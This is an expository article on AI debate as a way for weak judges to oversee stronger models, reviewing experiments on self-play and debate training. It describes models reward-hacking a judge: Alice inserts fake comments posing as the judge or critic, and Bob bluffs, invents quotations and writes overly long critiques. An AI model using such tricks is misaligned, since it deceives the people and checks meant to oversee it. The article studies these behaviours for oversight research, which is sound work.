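Barnes and colleagues preferred problems that careful judges often got wrong but that the debaters understood well. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs, caused trouble because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. An honest debater would have had the right answer but no explanation to break down for the judge. Questions whose "wrong" answer turned out to have a reasonable case also caused trouble. The liars therefore escaped on questions with a clear answer and a well-informed opponent, where lies should have been easiest to refute.

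### Who picks the answer

In the digit game and the physics debates, the experimenters decided who would defend the truth. Irving and colleagues did this partly because people may be inclined to tell the truth, while AI systems might not be. They argued that if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to optimal play would become honest. Assigning sides can test the two premises, but not which opening a debater would choose.

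Most later experiments have the same limit. Carro and colleagues told each debater which statement to defend and forbade it to concede. Training can have this limit too. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models against copies of themselves but gave each debater the wrong answer half the time. This rewards a model for defending whatever answer it is given and doesn't teach it which answer to open with. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had already proposed the missing step of training an AI debater to generate its own answer and convince a judge of it.

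Kenton and colleagues' 2024 open debates were a partial step, because one model's own preference determined the chosen answer. When that answer was wrong, the judge was much more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy, where a model argues for its chosen answer with no opponent. This is evidence that the false answers a model is inclined to give are easier to refute when Bob can attack them. But the model had not learned from winning or losing, so how often it chose the right answer reflects what it knew rather than what debate rewards.

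Later experiments let the first model write an answer instead of picking one from a list. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposing models solved between 60.5% and 73.7% of the problems alone. The judges were weaker, sometimes by a wide margin. On one set of visual puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. Later in the year, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems and found that the critic's benefit depended on the judge being above a certain level of ability. With so few pairs of models, it is hard to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the critic's advantage over the judge. Either way, a critic can make false openings less attractive only if the judge can use what it says.

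### Choosing the opening that survives attack

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) came closer to measuring how an incentive to win affects the opening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by estimating the probability that the solution was correct. The team chose 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, including programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

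The researchers then calculated which solution a proposer would submit if it made n attempts and kept the one with the best score. The critic could also make several attempts and keep the most damaging one. With enough attempts on both sides, a solution's score approaches the judge's belief after the strongest available critique, which is its value as an opening in a two-statement debate. This method can show which openings an incentive to win would favour without retraining a model.

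Without a critic, as the proposer made more attempts at the programming problems, its solutions won more often but were correct less often, because the judge preferred certain faulty programs to sound ones. Adding a critic reversed this, and it had a similar effect on the formal proofs. On the visual puzzles, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic. Letting the proposer think for longer could not replace the critic on programs or puzzles, but it did better than debate on proofs.

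Surprisingly, it made no measurable difference on average whether the critic kept its best critique or gave its first one. The choice did matter on questions that a single counterexample could settle. In one, a program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network with several arms. Its formula fitted the sample in the question but was wrong in general. In a weak critique, the critic tried small cases, miscalculated one, and concluded that the formula was matching by accident. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that the answer for a centre with two neighbours is 4, where the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

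The critic had made another mistake. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and four more on average to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The formula is wrong either way, so Bob deserved to win, but the judge had accepted a wrong calculation. The same judge might also accept a wrong calculation against a correct program.

### Training the first debater on its own answers

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to win with openings it wrote itself, the closest test so far of the claim about Alice's first move. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both sides, solving a competition-style mathematics problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share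 of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. Each training step sampled several versions of either Alice's turn or Bob's, played each one through to a verdict, and reinforced the versions that scored best. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

They compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the same judge scored her solutions without Bob taking part. In the other, a program rewarded her directly for correct answers, which shows roughly how good she could become. The table gives her best accuracy on problems not used in training.

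| How Alice's reward was set | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but this was a modest gain of two percentage points, and the researchers admit that their estimate of its reliability is overconfident because many of the samples came from the same problems. They put more weight on the later stages of training, when Alice's accuracy fell from its peak with the judge alone, even as her reward kept rising, whereas with Bob her accuracy stayed near the peak. This matters for questions nobody can check, because a developer would not know when to stop training.

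When Alice trained with only the judge, she learned to insert comments into her solutions as though the judge or Bob had written them. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The trick worked even when her answers were wrong. When Bob could reply, she did not develop such tricks, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The false openings that had been winning became less valuable once Bob could attack them, as the argument from refutability predicts.

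In another experiment, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she often did, and once wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. After training, her best accuracy was about the same as that of an Alice without the instruction. The reward for winning therefore overcame an explicit instruction to open with a wrong answer. But this also happened when there was no Bob, so debate can't fully explain the result. Kenton and colleagues also point out that an instruction is much easier to override than a learned habit of deception.

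The training showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters become worse at exposing lies through lack of practice. Kenton and colleagues played versions of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Both improved at first, and after about 40% of training the results were fairly stable. But the versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test would not detect a slower cycle. It also can't rule out that a better reply existed that Bob never found.

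### When Bob learns to bluff

Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But every vote for Alice reduced his reward, so instead of becoming honest, he learned to attack whatever she wrote. Some of his objections were fair, such as pointing out skipped steps, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but the results were no better than with the judge alone.

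When the researchers set no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long replies. This is close to the case in which every opening loses, so Alice gains nothing by telling the truth. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think that, with current models, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

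A judge that was not allowed to reason before voting did worse, often believing Bob when he invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a rebuttal raised her accuracy almost to the level she reached without one when the judge could reason first. With the judge that could reason first, a rebuttal made no difference. It also made no difference in the experiments of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, while Arcadia Alignment found that it helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs. These results bear on how much the last word matters, but the proposed answer always came before the critique, so none of them isolates the effect of speaking order on the choice of opening.

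Alice can improve even while Bob is misleading the judge. If his bluffs cut the true answer's chance of winning to 30% and the false answer's to 10%, the judge is wrong about most true answers, but the truth is still the better opening. Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues told both debaters to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, yet Alice's accuracy reached about the same peak as it did without those instructions. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which Alice's accuracy rose while Bob learned to win with baseless criticism. Alice's improvement helps only users who go by her opening instead of the judge's verdict.

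The evidence conflicts on whether Bob needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did as well as an optimised one. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn did no better than no critic, and they concluded that training Bob alongside Alice was essential. The results may differ because Alice faced much less pressure in Arcadia Alignment's study. Choosing the best of ten or twenty attempts can only bring out answers that the model already gives, while training can develop a trick and apply it to thousands of questions. Arcadia Alignment accepts that its method can't detect such tricks.

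Bob also made little progress when Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether her answer was right or wrong. A separate test showed that he could learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. He found it easier to recognise a false opening than to convince this judge that it was false, which may help explain why Alice's accuracy levelled off below what direct rewards achieved.

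These experiments used AI judges and problems whose answers a program can check. The mathematics training also left out part of what makes debate efficient in theory. In the prime-counting game, one false claim settles the debate. But the judge in the mathematics training had to rule on Alice's final answer, which can be correct even if her argument is faulty. So when Bob exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.

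Researchers have only started to train debaters under the newer protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate, on questions with checkable answers about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives.
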